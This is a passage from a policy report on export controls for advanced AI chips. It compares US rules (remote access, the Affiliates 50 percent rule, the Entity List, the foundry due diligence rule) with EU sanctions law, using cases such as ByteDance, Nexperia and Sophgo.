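In March 2026, Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with Singapore-based Aolani Cloud to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani would buy the systems, and ByteDance would use them for AI research and development outside China. Aolani said that it followed the rules and that ByteDance would be one of many customers, according to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*. Nvidia said the rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries"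 by design, and the law at the time did allow this.

Under the November 2026 rule, a seller that knew about the plan would need a licence. The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 333 B200s, so ByteDance would exceed it by using 1 percent of the 36,000 chips.

Morrison Foerster explains how BIS tried to prevent operators from getting round the threshold:

- An operator cannot simply divide the chips between several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one.
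- The rule also covers a change of use. If the German data centre buys its H100s for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.
- A manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building the controlled chips into a foreign product with little other American content.

The headquarters test still has no minimum quantity, so the Frankfurt company needs a US licence to buy even one H100 server. But a nearby data centre with no other Chinese customers can rent the company 94 eight-chip H100 servers without reaching the threshold. Ten unlinked data centres could each do the same. Training one large model across them would be hard, but the company could easily use them to run finished models for customers.

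The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social-media users or products for online shoppers. This matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose main product depends on one. BIS argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day, so the exemption depends on whether the company renting out the chips knows how its customer is using them.

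Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise, under the rule, they "face future export restrictions". The deadline seems to apply to a Chinese company's subsidiary that runs its own data centre for its parent, even if it bought its chips during the gap. BIS decides these applications case by case. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "contestable" claims in the rule about whether some earlier rental deals were legal, so an operator may worry that applying for a licence will draw attention to its own earlier deals.

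### Bills in Congress and the European position

The November rule controls chips, not their rental, so a data centre with chips that are not subject to the EAR can rent them to anyone. The Remote Access Security Act, a proposal in Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access directly. Asia Times reported in September 2026 that lawmakers from both parties were pushing legislation to close the loophole. It also said President Trump and President Xi Jinping were likely to discuss, at a White House meeting planned for 24 September, whether Chinese companies could keep using Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. BIS can change the November rule after such a meeting much more easily than Congress could repeal a law. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

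The EU Dual-Use Regulation does not base licence requirements on where a buyer or its parent company is headquartered, and it has no rule on renting out computing power. A server that stays in Frankfurt is not exported. A German data centre can therefore rent any number of H100s to a civilian company in Beijing without an EU licence, but it may need a US licence because its chips are subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

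The Commission could propose a European rule on remote access as part of its review of the regulation, although the public consultation closed a month before BIS published its own rule.

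## Ownership tests for blacklisted companies

The headquarters test covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them, but not the other things a data centre buys. If the Rotterdam distributor sells ordinary American network switches to the company in Kuala Lumpur, US law does not normally restrict the sale because of the buyer's parent, even if that parent, the Beijing group, is on BIS's Entity List. BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to change this, but suspended it under a trade truce with China after it had been in force for six weeks. During those weeks, the rule contributed to a dispute over a Dutch chipmaker that is still in the courts.

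### What an Entity List entry does

To list a foreign organisation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation has acted against US interests or may well do so. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote but removes them only unanimously, according to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). A single department can therefore keep a company on the list for years.

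Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications, generally with a presumption of denial (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). For some companies the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including cables and office software, and for others only items on the US control list. It applies whether the listed company is the buyer, the end user or an intermediary that receives the goods, and most licence exceptions are unavailable. A footnote to some entries, including Huawei's, also extends the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made goods.

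A listing is still much milder than a full financial sanction. It does not freeze the company's money or stop Americans from buying its products, and a European firm can keep selling it goods outside the EAR.

### Why a separate subsidiary is not covered

Without an ownership rule, BIS applies what it calls the "legally distinct" standard. A listing covers a company's branches, even those that trade under another name, but it does not cover a subsidiary unless BIS lists the subsidiary too. Applied Materials could therefore keep supplying SMIC's unlisted affiliates after BIS listed SMIC.

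The old standard also generally limits an entry to the country under which the company is listed. If BIS has listed a company under China, the entry normally doesn't cover its sales office in Malaysia, even though the office is part of the same company. Before the Affiliates Rule, only three entries applied worldwide. A seller must still get a licence if it has information that the goods are really for the listed company, but the listed company has no reason to volunteer this.

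Registering a new company takes days. Before BIS can restrict that company, it has to discover it, put the case to the committee and publish a rule, and by then the owner may have registered another. BIS gave this as its main reason for the Affiliates Rule but offered no figures on how often listed companies had used new companies to obtain goods.

### The 50 percent rule

The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which listed parties hold 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. It applies the same ownership test to parties on the Military End-User List and to people and companies under certain Treasury sanctions. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury, which has long applied a 50 percent rule to its own sanctions. Companies in the United States are exempt, even if a listed company wholly owns them, and so are affiliates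 whose only connection to the list is an owner at a listed address.

The rule applies to a data-centre company if one listed Chinese company holds 30 percent of it, another holds 25 percent and a Malaysian pension fund holds the rest, because the listed stakes add up to 55 percent. If the 30 percent owner needs a licence only for items on the control list, but the 25 percent owner needs one for everything subject to the EAR, the data-centre company also needs one for everything subject to the EAR. BIS's own example has stakes of 35 and 15 percent, and the result is the same whichever owner has the larger stake. In an example from Baker McKenzie, an Entity List company's restrictions extend to a company in which it holds only 2 percent, because a company on the Military End-User List holds another 48 percent.

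This first case is also where the rule would add most to the controls on AI chips. The headquarters test depends on whether a company has an ultimate parent in China, and a company with two Chinese minority owners may not have one.

In the second case, a listed company owns 50 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 50 percent of the data-centre company. BIS starts at the top and decides at each step whether the rule applies. It does not multiply the percentages, which would give the listed company a 25 percent stake in the data-centre company. Because the listed company owns 50 percent of the holding company, BIS treats the holding company like its owner. The rule then also covers the data-centre company, because the holding company owns 50 percent of it.

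Under the same method, a company can escape the rule even when a listed company holds a much larger stake in it. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) describes a structure in which a listed company owns 40 percent of another company directly and 49 percent of a holding company that owns the other 60 percent. The listed company's economic share is 40 + (0.49 × 60), or 69.4 percent. But because it owns less than 50 percent of the holding company, the holding company's stake is excluded and only the direct 40 percent counts.

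| Listed company's stakes | Economic share of the data-centre company | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the holding company, which owns 50% | 25% | Yes |
| 49% of the holding company, which owns 100% | 49% | No |
| 49% of the holding company, which owns 60%, plus 40% directly | 69.4% | Probably not |

The last answer is only "probably" because it comes from Treasury guidance that BIS has not explicitly repeated. Davis Polk expects BIS to follow that guidance, since BIS says it is adopting the same rule as the Treasury.

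In the third case, the listed group owns 49 percent of the data-centre company, appoints three of its five directors and supplies its chief executive. A friendly investor owns the other 51 percent and never objects. The rule does not apply, because it depends on ownership, not control. But according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a seller still has to watch for red flags, the warning signs that BIS expects exporters to investigate. A large minority stake and shared directors are both red flags. The distributor could sell the switches if it investigated the buyer and was satisfied that the listed group would not end up with them. BIS could also list the data-centre company by name.

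### When the seller cannot find the percentage

A seller may learn that a listed company has a stake in the buyer without learning how large the stake is. The Affiliates Rule added a warning sign for this situation, Red Flag 29. The seller must find out the percentage or, if it can't, apply for a licence and explain what it did to find out. If BIS establishes that listed companies' stakes are below 50 percent, it returns the application because no licence is necessary.

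A seller that does not know about the listed owner has no such duty to stop, but it is still liable if the stake turns out to be 50 percent or more. Liability is strict, so the seller's ignorance affects only the size of the penalty. Before the rule, a small exporter could check the buyer's name against the US government's combined screening list. That list would be incomplete under the rule because it omits affiliates that BIS has not named.

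### The suspension and what China gave for it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, after President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea. Neither of its two suspension notices mentions China. The first, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), provided for the whole rule to return automatically after a year. BIS filed the second, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), on 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension was due to end. It keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

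For now, the old standard applies again in full, including the gap for a listed company's foreign sales offices. BIS has suspended the rule but not withdrawn it, so the rule will take effect again in January unless BIS acts.

China suspended several of its own controls in return, and in November 2026 it extended these suspensions too:

- Controls from October 2025 on rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology remain on hold until 10 January, the same date as the Affiliates Rule, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).
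- A ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations is suspended for two months from 10 November. Chinese exporters must still apply for a licence for each sale, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) explains.
- A near-total ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States is on hold until 27 January (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

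China has kept the ban on dual-use exports to the US military that it announced in 2024 alongside the gallium measure, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

China's October 2025 rare-earth controls included a 50 percent rule. The Commerce Ministry would in principle refuse licences for foreign companies on its control lists and for subsidiaries in which those companies held 50 percent or more. It announced the rule ten days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule.

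Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reported no change in tariffs. Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces its latest chip rules and is keeping the option to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The Affiliates Rule has therefore become something to bargain over, which makes it hard for a company to decide whether to pay for ownership research it may need in five weeks or never.

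### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors. They cost a few cents each, and a modern car contains hundreds of them. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech took control of Nexperia in 2019. In December 2024 BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List for helping the Chinese government acquire companies with sensitive chipmaking capabilities.

Nexperia was a separate Dutch company, so it could keep buying American equipment and software. The Affiliates Rule ended this on 29 September 2025, because Wingtech owned all of Nexperia. A temporary licence still allowed deliveries to affiliates in the Netherlands and other friendly countries for about two months (BIS gave the expiry date as both 28 November and 1 December). The licence did not cover Nexperia's largest packaging plant, in Dongguan in southern China.

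The next day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used an emergency law from 1952 to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He cited serious governance failures and a risk that Europe would lose the company's technology and production. In early October, at the request of other Nexperia executives, a specialist chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech. It also put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a court-appointed administrator.

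The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. But court papers showed that in June 2025 US officials had told the Dutch Foreign Ministry that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to be exempt from the coming restrictions. This does not prove that the Affiliates Rule caused the intervention, because the court could have acted solely on the executives' complaint about Zhang's dealings with another company he owned. But the rule set a deadline and the Dutch knew what would satisfy US officials, so the timing was probably not a coincidence.

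On 4 October, China's Commerce Ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting. Nexperia makes most of its wafers, the silicon discs it cuts into chips, in Germany and Britain, but the head of the Chinese unit told Yicai Global that about 70 percent of the company's shipments came from the Dongguan plant (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada, and the German parts maker Bosch put some workers on shorter hours. Changing suppliers was slow because carmakers have to test and approve even a cheap part before they use it.

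At the end of October, Nexperia's Dutch managers stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit had not paid for them. China began to exempt chips for civilian use after the truce, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025, but the company remained divided. The court kept Zhang suspended and ordered an investigation in February 2026.

Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations now compete. The Chinese unit says it was mass-producing chips on larger, 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after losing its European ones (Zhang, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in the state newspaper China Daily, 2026). The Dutch company is suing Wingtech and three others for $2 billion, alleging that they built a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). It also booked $1.18 billion in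 one-off losses for 2025, more than half of its annual revenue of $2.04 billion, after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026).

In November 2026 Nexperia's court-appointed officials began asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). A Dutch court has ordered Wingtech not to interfere.

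The size of that stake could decide Nexperia's position under US law. If the Affiliates Rule returns in January, it will probably cover Nexperia again, because Wingtech still owns its shares even though it no longer controls them or runs the company. A new investor with 51 percent would take Wingtech below the threshold, but one with a minority stake would not. Nexperia could also ask the BIS committee for an exclusion, which is available to affiliates that pose no significant risk of diversion. It would have a strong case, because it is a Dutch company under court supervision and in open conflict with its blacklisted owner.

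### Ownership and control in EU law

The EU already has both kinds of test, but in its sanctions law. When the Council freezes a company's assets, nobody in the EU may make money or "economic resources" available to it, directly or indirectly. A server counts as an economic resource because the company could sell it or use it to earn money. Under the Council's guidance, supplying an unlisted company normally counts as supplying a sanctioned company that controls it or owns at least half of it.

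The Commission's guidance also adds stakes together, and its example uses holdings of 30 and 25 percent. If the first data-centre company's two owners were under an EU asset freeze, the EU would therefore treat the company much as BIS would.

A company whose 49 percent owner can appoint a majority of its board would be treated differently under the EU and US tests, because the EU counts that power as a sign of control. Other signs are holding a majority of the votes under an agreement with other shareholders and having the right to use the company's assets as one's own. The EU presumes that goods sold to a controlled company will reach or benefit its sanctioned owner, but the seller can rebut this by showing that they will not. The US Affiliates Rule gives a seller no such defence once the combined stakes of listed owners reach 50 percent.

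None of this applies to ordinary exports of AI chips under the EU Dual-Use Regulation. The EU can sanction a Chinese company only if all 27 member governments agree, and most of the Chinese companies it has sanctioned in recent years were accused of helping Russia. The EU's Russia sanctions also list companies, some of them Chinese, to which almost all dual-use exports are forbidden. This list is the EU's closest equivalent to the Entity List, but it appears to cover only the companies it names, so it has the same gap for subsidiaries that BIS was trying to close.

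### Ownership or control

Both tests are meant to find companies that would pass goods to a listed owner or use them on its behalf. Ownership is only a rough guide to this. For example, the Affiliates Rule would cover Nexperia, which is suing its owner, but not the data-centre company whose listed shareholder picks the chief executive.

With a fixed threshold, a listed company also knows exactly how much it has to sell to avoid the rule. In the first case, the 25 percent owner could sell a 6 percent stake in the company to the pension fund. The listed stakes would fall to 49 percent, and probably nothing would change in how the company was run. BIS has asked for comments on a lower threshold, but a 25 percent threshold would also cover companies in which a listed firm is only a passive investor, and owners would restructure to hold 24 percent.

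A listed company that sells a real majority to evade the rule gives up half the profits and has to trust a partner that could vote against it. It avoids these drawbacks only if the partner is a front, such as an employee's cousin who holds the shares on its behalf. The rule's reference to indirect ownership would probably cover that arrangement, but someone has to prove that the partner is a front.

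A control test would catch more of these structures, but the evidence is usually in private documents such as shareholder agreements and loan contracts. The distributor could ask the buyer for these documents but could not know whether it had received them all, so two careful sellers could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

Even the simpler test takes a lot of work to follow. BIS estimated that the Affiliates Rule would produce 245 more licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each. The total, about 120 hours a year for all exporters combined, is plausible only because it leaves out the time spent researching buyers' ownership. Davis Polk reads the rule as expecting sellers to obtain ownership information in nearly all transactions, and most of those buyers will have no listed owner. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) predicted that many more companies would have to pay for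 screening tools with ownership data, and noted that none of these tools has complete data.

It is better for sellers to apply the ownership test and for the government to judge control. A distributor can reasonably be expected to read a share register, but not to discover a secret agreement between shareholders, which an intelligence service might find. The Affiliates Rule comes close to this division, since BIS can still list a company that a listed group controls with a 49 percent stake. But the rule doesn't protect a seller that searched properly and was deceived. If sellers that can document such a search had a defence, BIS would impose slightly fewer penalties, and small exporters would have more reason to do the research. At present, a thorough search that misses a hidden owner leaves them just as liable as no search, although the fine may be smaller.

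## Watchlists of shell companies and suspicious addresses

An ownership test works only if company records show the real owner. Suppose the Beijing group's agent registers a new company in Prague, with a Czech office worker as its only shareholder and director, and the company orders twenty H100 servers from the Rotterdam distributor. Its records show no Chinese parent, so the headquarters test does not seem to apply, and servers can normally move between EU member states without an EU licence. To stop the sale, somebody has to notice that the company is a front.

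Governments can help by publishing the names and addresses of suspect buyers or by warning sellers privately, and the United States does both. The EU has no common watchlist of buyers for dual-use exports, so its exporters rely on a few partial substitutes.

### How a shell company hides the buyer

Setting up a shell company is quick, cheap and usually legal. Hong Kong's company registry normally approves an online application within about an hour. A business-services firm can supply a nominee director, who is listed as the director but takes instructions from someone else. The firm can also provide an address, often a single room that many other companies use.

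A new shell company has no trading history, which is also true of an honest start-up, and it usually has no accounts to file in its first year. It orders the goods, pays with the real buyer's money and gives a freight company's warehouse as the delivery address. If a government lists it, the people behind it change its name or register another company.

BIS put Tenco Technology Company on the Entity List in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026). BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 because Tenco had each time taken a new name that seemed unrelated to the old one. A renamed company normally keeps its registration number, so a seller that records the number can still recognise it, but a newly registered company has both a new name and a new number.

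A buyer with official approval may still show signs of being a shell company. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reported that the two companies had empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned suppliers of the Chinese military. Shell companies can also rent chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese-linked users have hidden behind intermediaries to rent computing power in countries with permissive rules.

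### What the American lists and letters require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began listing addresses without company names on 12 June 2024, starting with eight in Hong Kong, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression* (2024). The restrictions apply to any company that uses one of these addresses and takes part in a sale as purchaser, intermediary, recipient or end user. BIS wanted the listings to make business-services firms vet their clients more carefully, since one smuggler can now make an address useless to every other tenant.

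The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added four more addresses that November. The bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, added three more in Hong Kong. BIS numbers the addresses, and the highest number was then 18.

Four of the eleven Hong Kong addresses in the first and last of these batches are in one building, the Ho King Commercial Centre in Mong Kok. BIS lists individual rooms, so a shell company can escape an entry by moving to another room in the building. The entries also spell the building's name and street in two ways each, and Rooms 1605 and 1605A have separate entries. Screening software that looks for exact matches will miss some of these addresses. A seller that treated the whole building as suspect would also flag its honest tenants.

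Some sellers don't know their customers' addresses. *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) quotes an industry official whose company does not always ask for an address at the point of sale.

Address entries add little to the controls on the fastest AI chips, because US law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so an H100 sold there needs a licence anyway. When BIS added addresses in June 2024 and October 2025, the reasons it gave concerned Russia and Iran. The entries matter more for ordinary electronics. The October 2025 entries cover everything on the US control list, including many slow chips that could otherwise go to Hong Kong without a licence, and some unlisted goods.

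The Unverified List is milder. BIS uses it for foreign companies that it cannot confirm are genuine, typically because officials were unable to complete a check on earlier shipments. A listing does not create a new licence requirement, but sellers can no longer use licence exceptions for that buyer. Before shipping goods that need no licence, they must get a signed statement from the buyer saying who it is and how it will use the goods. The regulations, published on eCFR, let the buyer ask BIS to remove it from the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 744* (2025), which contains the list, gives the same Yerevan address for two of the Armenian companies.

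BIS can also impose a licence requirement by private letter, as it did with Applied Materials in 2020 and Nvidia in 2025. By June 2024 it had told more than 130 American distributors about extra restrictions on shipments to known suppliers of Russia. Since January 2025, the regulations have explicitly stated that BIS can use a letter to tell a company that particular foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR.

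A letter does not alert the shell company, and BIS can send one without waiting for the committee that runs the Entity List. But the letter binds only the company that receives it. If one distributor turns the shell company away, the shell company can go to another that never got a letter. BIS also sends milder letters that do not require a licence but name a suspect buyer, whose name the recipient must then treat as a red flag.

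Published red flags apply to every buyer, listed or not. In May 2025 guidance for sellers of AI chips, BIS warned about customers founded after the October 2022 controls and data centres that cannot show they have enough power and cooling for the chips they order. Sharing an address with an Entity List company is also a red flag. A seller that cannot resolve a red flag should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

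| US tool | What the seller must do | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for a company | Get a licence for the items in the entry | Everyone |
| Entity List entry for an address | Get a licence for those items if any company at the address takes part in the sale | Everyone |
| Unverified List | Stop using licence exceptions; get a signed statement for goods that need no licence | Everyone |
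| Letter imposing a licence requirement | Get a licence for the sales the letter describes | The recipient |
| Letter warning about a buyer | Investigate before selling | The recipient |
| Published red flags | Investigate before selling | Everyone |

These lists need constant updating, and BIS has not always kept up. Koren and Spicher found that BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. After October 2025, when the Commerce Department paused export-control actions affecting China as part of the trade truce, BIS added none for more than eight months, the longest gap since 2008.

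BIS has since resumed adding companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reported that on 25 November 2026 BIS published entries for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The companies now need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse it. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but it did not say that they had diverted any.

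### What European exporters can check

The EU's closest equivalent to the Entity List is the list of companies in its Russia sanctions. In October 2025 the EU added 45 companies to it, including 12 in mainland China or Hong Kong. But the Council can list only companies with some link to Russia's war, so it could not list a front company that buys chips for the Chinese army and has never dealt with Russia.

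The refusal notices that member states share are also of limited use. If another state has refused an essentially identical sale, the Dutch authorities must consult that state before approving theirs, but they can still approve it if they explain why.

Exporters cannot search these notices. A sale counts as essentially identical to a refused one only if it involves much the same goods and the same end user or consignee. If Germany refuses a licence for a sale to a trading company in Dubai and the buyer tries again in Rotterdam through a new company, the German notice will not match the new sale.

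Some governments warn companies directly. Germany, for example, sends its exporters confidential early-warning letters about suspicious attempts to buy sensitive goods. A Dutch distributor would not normally receive one, even if the same buyer sent it an identical order.

Many European companies therefore screen their customers against the American lists. They have to do this for anything subject to the EAR. For other goods, a careful exporter would still want to know why a buyer was listed.

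None of this would necessarily stop the sale to Prague. The company is too new to be on any list, and no official sees the order because the sale needs no EU licence, so only the distributor could spot that the company is a front.

### How TSMC-made chips reached Huawei

The most important known case of a front in the chip industry involved an operating company rather than a shell. US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List at the time.

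Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes an August 2026 letter from John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China. He wrote that Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies for its Ascend processors, and called Sophgo a front company for Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

Sophgo had engineers, products and a trading history, so a search for empty offices and new registrations would have found little. The best evidence was the design it sent to TSMC. But a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may struggle to work out a chip's speed from a design file, and its contract may forbid it to analyse the file.

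In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required foundries to treat any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a likely AI chip, whatever the customer said. BIS (2025) later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the speed threshold. A customer could also order dies just below the limit and have another company package them into a faster product.

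### How the foundry rule reverses the burden of proof

In January 2025, BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule, which covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that it is controlled under 3A090.a and is for data centres. A customer's statement to the contrary no longer counts unless BIS has a reason to trust the customer.

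The 2025 rule gives three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on BIS's approved list or has a temporary status called "authorised". The first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and three European chip designers: Infineon, NXP and Nokia.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries, and certifies that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
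- An approved packaging company certifies the same thing. The first list had 24 of these companies.

If the finished chip has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry calculates the transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up all the dies in the package. If a process fits 90 million per square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre die counts as 27 billion transistors, which is below the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 54 billion, which is well above it. The rule relies on whoever does the packaging because a foundry that ships bare dies cannot know how many will end up in the same product.

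If the rule had applied to Sophgo's orders, Sophgo's own statement about the chip's speed would not have counted, because a Chinese designer cannot be approved or authorised. A trusted company would have had to package the chip and certify its transistor count, and a large AI processor would almost certainly have failed that check.

Front companies in friendly countries could become authorised more easily. Until April 2026, a designer with headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country could become authorised if it had no Chinese parent and agreed to provide information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passed on to BIS. The foundry also had to answer questions on a form, such as whether the customer seemed to be overpaying or had named a freight company as the final destination. A front company with a convincing local owner might have passed. Since then, a designer has had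 to apply for full approval, and its authorised status runs out 180 days after it applies. BIS therefore investigates the designer itself instead of relying entirely on the foundry.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out that the rule affects far more than AI chips. A chip for a car or a router may need a licence if nobody on BIS's lists can vouch for it. BIS expected only 375 more licence applications a year, but CSIS doubted that the agency could handle the information its new rules required.

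BIS's May 2025 announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule caused confusion about the foundry rule, as it did about the headquarters test. Tom's Hardware reported that the announcement also covered the foundry rule, but Moolenaar wrote in his letter only that it "created ambiguity". The confusion cannot explain how Huawei got its chips from TSMC, because TechInsights had found one of them seven months before the announcement.

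In November 2026, BIS made the presumption harder to overcome for designers that are neither approved nor authorised and are in countries where AI chips need a licence, as Morrison Foerster explains. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper, reports that BIS sharply cut back the approved-packager route to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies in third countries, and that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms could lose business.

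### Why most flagged customers are innocent

The Rotterdam distributor cannot count transistors, so it has to screen its customers. In a hypothetical example, a large distributor has 10,000 customers, 20 of which are front companies. Its screening catches 80 percent of the fronts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest customers.

The check flags 16 of the 20 fronts and 2 percent of the 9,980 honest customers, or about 200. Fronts therefore make up about 7 percent of the roughly 216 flagged customers. If each takes three hours to investigate, the work will take one employee about 16 weeks. The other four fronts pass the check, and the distributor may trust them more as a result.

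The check sounds accurate, but honest customers outnumber fronts by about 500 to 1, so even a small error rate produces a lot of false alarms. Reducing that rate does much more to improve the flagged list than catching a few more fronts:

| Invented check | Fronts caught | Honest customers flagged | Fronts as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 2% | 16 of 20 | About 200 | 7% |
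| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 19 of 20 | About 200 | 9% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 16 of 20 | About 50 | 24% |

Name matching tends to do badly on both measures. It cannot find a front that no government has listed, and it flags honest companies because many Chinese companies have similar names in English. Loosening the match to allow for spelling variations causes more false alarms, while tightening it lets renamed companies through.

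Company registers provide better clues, such as a recent founding date, a director who sits on dozens of boards or an address that a listed company once used. Each clue is weak because honest companies often have the same features. A combination is stronger if the clues are independent. A nominee director and a shared address, for example, often come from the same business-services firm, so the two together are little more suspicious than either alone.

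The distributor would most like to know the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. EU law used to require member states to let anyone look up the beneficial owners of companies in their registers. On 22 November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case about Luxembourg's register, ruling that it interfered too much with owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, then closed their registers to the general public.

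A 2024 directive requires member states to give people with a legitimate interest access to their registers of company ownership, and most of these provisions must be in place by July 2026. Those who qualify include companies that are about to do business with someone and want to avoid links to money laundering. It is less clear whether a distributor worried about chip diversion would qualify. Access also wouldn't expose a convincing nominee, since the register relies heavily on what the company reports. It often doesn't help with buyers outside the EU. Hong Kong companies, for example, must keep a record of who controls them, but only law-enforcement officials can inspect it.

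### The case for a shared watchlist

A government can make screening much easier by telling the distributor which customers to check. Suppose officials have tips about 100 of the 10,000 customers, and 10 of those 100 are fronts. The same check, applied only to the 100, would flag about 10 customers, 8 of them fronts. The results improve because fronts make up 1 in 10 of the customers checked, instead of 1 in 500.

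The United States and the EU each have information about suspicious buyers that the other could use. If Germany refuses a licence for a front company in Dubai, an American distributor has no way of finding out. BIS's warning letters went to more than 130 American distributors but not to their European competitors. A shared list would stop a front company flagged on one side of the Atlantic from trying suppliers on the other. It would also help European officials who suspect a buyer but lack the evidence to require a licence for an unlisted chip.

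Many of the best tips come from intelligence services, which worry that a list would reveal their sources. If the Prague company appeared on a list a week after its director made a phone call, he could guess that someone had intercepted the call. Sharing the entry with 27 European governments would make a leak more likely, and sharing it with thousands of exporters would make one almost certain. The services could provide the name without the evidence, but European officials would then have to restrict a company without knowing why.

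Courts would object to that as well. BIS could list Megaspeed without saying it had diverted any chips, but European courts expect more evidence. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of an EU asset freeze on the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, because the authorities had produced no evidence for the allegations against him. A watchlist is milder than an asset freeze, but a company that lost its suppliers after being listed would have a similar complaint.

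The two sides also treat appeals differently. A company on the Entity List can ask the committee that listed it to reconsider, but Congress has exempted these decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. A company under EU sanctions can take the Council to court, and an exporter refused a licence can normally appeal under national law. If a Dutch official stopped a sale solely because of a US listing, a Dutch judge would want to see the reasons for the listing, which only the US government would have.

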